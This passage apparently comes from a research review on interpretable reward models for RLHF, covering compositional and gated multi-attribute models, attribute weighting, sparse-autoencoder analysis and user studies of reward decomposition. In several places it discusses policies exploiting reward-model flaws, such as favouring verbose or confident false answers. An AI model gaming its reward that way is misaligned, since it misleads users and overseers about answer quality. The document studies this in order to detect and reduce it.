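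$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c \,\big(r_c(A) - r_c(B)\big)\Big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the rating for feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score. The preference data determine only 14 weights, whereas fine-tuning an ordinary preference model adjusts billions of parameters.

Go and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP, a collection of preferences between replies on Reddit. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter language model, as an ordinary preference model. They also built two compositional models, one by prompting Flan-T5-XL and the other by prompting GPT-3.5.

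To test for over-optimisation, they used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, and selected the best of a growing number of responses. They then measured the rank correlation between the average gold score and the average score from the model that selected the responses. In a separate test, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with a random one from the same 16.

| Preference model | Correlation with gold, HH-RLHF | Correlation with gold, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
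|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5 rows. The compositional model did better on every measure except the SHP win rate, where the difference is within the noise. The GPT-3.5 correlations are inflated because they cover selections from at most 16 responses, while the others cover selections from up to 256.

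A compositional model has so few weights to fit that it can't easily learn accidental patterns in the comparisons. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data, and the compositional pairs agreed much more closely than the ordinary pairs, even with only about 500 comparisons per model. More data can also help an ordinary model. An ordinary model trained on a larger and more varied collection had a win rate of 82.9% on HH-RLHF and 61.9% on SHP, about as good as the GPT-3.5 version.

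None of these tests involved training a policy with reinforcement learning. A policy could learn to exploit the prompted model's mistakes, and limiting the number of weights does not correct them. Scoring each response also takes 13 separate prompts.

### Weights that change with the prompt

The same weight on safety makes little sense for both maths homework and questions about poisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore let the weights vary. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings for 19 named attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt and produces a weight for each attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

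$$R(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r'_i(x, y)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight of attribute $i$ for prompt $x$, and $r'_i$ is its rating after a correction for length.

ArmoRM needs the correction because most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel this out. The researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

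$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With an ordinary correlation, which makes the arithmetic simpler, $\lambda$ is 0.6 if helpfulness and verbosity have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. A response rated one point wordier than another then needs a raw helpfulness lead of more than 0.6 points to stay ahead.

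This also removes credit from answers that are long because they are thorough. A correlation of zero across a whole dataset can also hide opposite biases on different kinds of prompt. Suppose the corrected helpfulness rating still favours long answers to requests for advice and short answers to maths problems, while the correctness rating does the reverse. If the gate relies on helpfulness for advice and correctness for maths, the reward will favour long answers on both.

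ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 83.6, and an Nvidia reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model may not come from the named attributes, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings in eight datasets and comparisons in ten.

ArmoRM's lead was also brief. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that ArmoRM scored 90.8 on the benchmark without its older test sets. By October 2024, a model that outputs a single score had reached 94.1 on the same measure, as reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

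A developer can list ArmoRM's 19 weighted ratings for any one response and see which of them made the reward high. Checking the model as a whole is harder because its gate sets 19 weights for each prompt, or 190,000 for 10,000 prompts, whereas Go and colleagues use the same 14 weights for every prompt. The gate might give safety almost no weight on a dangerous question that sounds innocent, and nobody would know without looking at that question.

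ArmoRM's gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so ArmoRM scores every response in a GRPO group with the same weighted sum. The policy therefore can't shift the weights by wording its answer differently. A developer could also search a large set of prompts for those with unusually low safety weights and examine them first.

### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

Scores with different names often overlap. HelpSteer2 is an Nvidia dataset of 21,362 responses, each rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes by at least three people. The table shows how closely four of them followed the fifth, helpfulness, and how well the raters agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

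| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.548 |

For reinforcement learning, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined the predicted scores using the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, which were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. Correctness had the largest weight, but moving all of that weight to helpfulness would barely change the combined score. Leaving coherence aside, the new and old totals would have a correlation of 0.98 on the human ratings, so it is hard to tell from data like these whether the weight on correctness should be 0.8 or zero.

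The compositional models show the same problem. Go and colleagues fitted both versions to the same human choices in HH-RLHF, yet several weights differed greatly:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 ratings | Weight with Flan-T5 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

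Helpfulness has the largest weight of all 14 in one version and the ninth largest in the other, and readability has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. The weights differ because the two language models rated the features differently and because overlap between the features made the weights less certain, not because people's preferences changed. If two scores always rise and fall together, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, so 0.3 and 0 fit the data as well as 0.5 and −0.2. The negative weight that Williams found for sycophancy is easier to trust, because that score correlated only weakly with the others.

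The choice between such weights starts to matter when a policy finds responses that score high on one rating and low on the other. Suppose a confident, false answer gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, while an honest, incomplete one gets 2 and 3. Nvidia's two weights give the honest answer a total of 3.7 and the false one 2.6. Putting all the weight on helpfulness reverses the order, with 5.8 for the false answer and 2.9 for the honest one. Answers like the false one are rare in data where the two ratings nearly coincide, but a policy may learn to write many of them during training.

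Predicting the extra attributes didn't make Nvidia's reward model more accurate either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0. The loss is small, and the five-attribute model gives the developer four more scores to inspect.

### Does a helpfulness score measure helpfulness?

A developer can check whether a helpfulness model rewards length by adding a paragraph that repeats part of the answer and scoring it again. If the score rises by 0.8, the model predicts that judges would choose the padded version 69% of the time. Separate models make such tests easier to interpret because the developer can say in advance which scores an edit should change.

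The tester still has to think of the right edit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) criticises methods that check only a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity and correctness, because the cause of a high score may not be on the list. It compares high-scoring and low-scoring responses, proposes explanations in plain language, and tests each one by adding the proposed feature to some responses and removing it from others.

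Prompted models can also fail to measure what their instructions describe. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, a reply said that Gian Lorenzo da Sica painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated its factual accuracy 0.28 standard deviations above average. The correct reply scored 1.69, but a developer who saw only the first score would not guess that the claim was false.

Summary statistics can obscure how much length matters to annotators. Verbosity hardly correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a later dataset, found words related to verbosity in 31.2% of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Perhaps annotators rejected some answers for being too long and others for being too short, and the two effects cancelled out in the correlation.

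A change in the policy's answers is also hard to interpret. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, its average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Its score on a benchmark that corrects for length rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so much of the extra text may have been useful.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to reduce such biases without naming them in advance. Their model describes each response by a list of factors and computes the reward as

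$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x, y)\, \Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the strength of factor $k$ in the response, and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative, so one factor can't cancel another. Training treats both as uncertain quantities and pushes them towards zero unless the comparisons justify a larger value. Ideally, a factor that only sometimes appears in better answers gets almost no weight.

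The researchers tested this on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. On RewardBench, they report that the weights strengthened a correct preference in 64.9% of examples and suppressed misleading factors in another 25.5%. These figures probably describe what happened to individual factors rather than whether the final judgment was correct, because together they cover about 90% of the examples, while the small model used for this analysis averaged 72.5% accuracy on the benchmark.

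The results for trained policies are less convincing. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO, using a larger version of the reward model, and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points across eight benchmarks. But the gains they list for the individual benchmarks average about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two-thirds of the larger gain comes from a single quiz benchmark. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the trained policy in 51% of their judgements and its starting model in 31%. This supports the method as a whole, but a policy trained on an ordinary reward model might also have beaten the starting model.

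The factors are also not preferences that a developer chose. After training, GPT-5 named them by looking at responses in which they were strong. Each name is a hypothesis that needs the same kind of testing as the label "helpfulness".

### Looking inside the reward model

Even an accurate safety score doesn't show which part of an answer lowered it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticize models with named attributes for this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and add that collecting a rating for every attribute is expensive. Their alternative learns from ordinary comparisons. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately, converts the reward model's internal activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 65,536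 features, and at most 192 are active for any response.

GPT-4o described the features from examples of text that activated them. One represents ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Another represents calculations, programming and other technical content. Its positive weight shows the developer that such content raises the reward, which a single score would hide. It doesn't show whether the reward model scores correct calculations higher than wrong ones.

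The developer can also edit a feature's weight directly. When Zhang and colleagues did this for a group of safety features, scores changed substantially on the responses they had targeted and very little elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a description of the features, because it shows that they affect the reward as expected. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) also finds features with recognisable themes but explicitly doesn't claim that they cause good reasoning.

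*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to study safety in an existing reward model. It looks for features that differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses, and keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. It then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the training data.

*reward-lens* (2026) adapts a wider set of tools to reward models. An ordinary reward model multiplies its final activations by a fixed list of weights to get the score, and those activations are roughly the sum of what each layer added, so a researcher can estimate how much each layer contributed. The library includes a tool for finding conflicts between parts of the reward, and it was tested on ArmoRM and on Skywork, which gives a single score. These methods work on both merged and separate models, so a developer can study a reward model's internals without keeping preferences apart.

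### Do people find more faults when they see separate scores?

No published study seems to have tested this with reward models for language models. The closest evidence comes from game-playing agents.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each move, another saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. On average, people who saw the bars explained the agent's behaviour better than those who didn't. But of the four groups, only the one that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the one that saw neither.

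The agent also had a fault. It expected large penalties for harming its own side, even from moves that attacked the enemy. Only eight people mentioned it, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, a result like this would occur less than 1% of the time, but the researchers picked it from 18 types of comment. About seven in eight people who saw the bars didn't mention the fault.

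In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 127 people to work out the priorities of driving agents and 159 to do the same for Pac-Man agents. Participants who saw a breakdown of the rewards did better in both games. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When shown randomly chosen moments, people with the breakdown judged its priorities correctly 44% of the time, and people without it 18%. The breakdown didn't make people more confident.

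*ExCritique* (2026) is closer to language models, though it concerns scores for AI-written explanations. When participants could inspect how the program calculated each score, they began to question the scores.

The game studies probably overstate the benefit for language models. A reward for eating a pill in Pac-Man measures exactly what it is named for, while a helpfulness score is a learned estimate, and its familiar name may lead people to trust it too much. In a direct test, reviewers would look for faults in several policies whose faults the researchers already know. Half of the reviewers would see only the total reward, and the other half would see the separate scores. At least one policy should exploit a score with a misleading name, and the researchers should count false alarms as well as the faults reviewers find.
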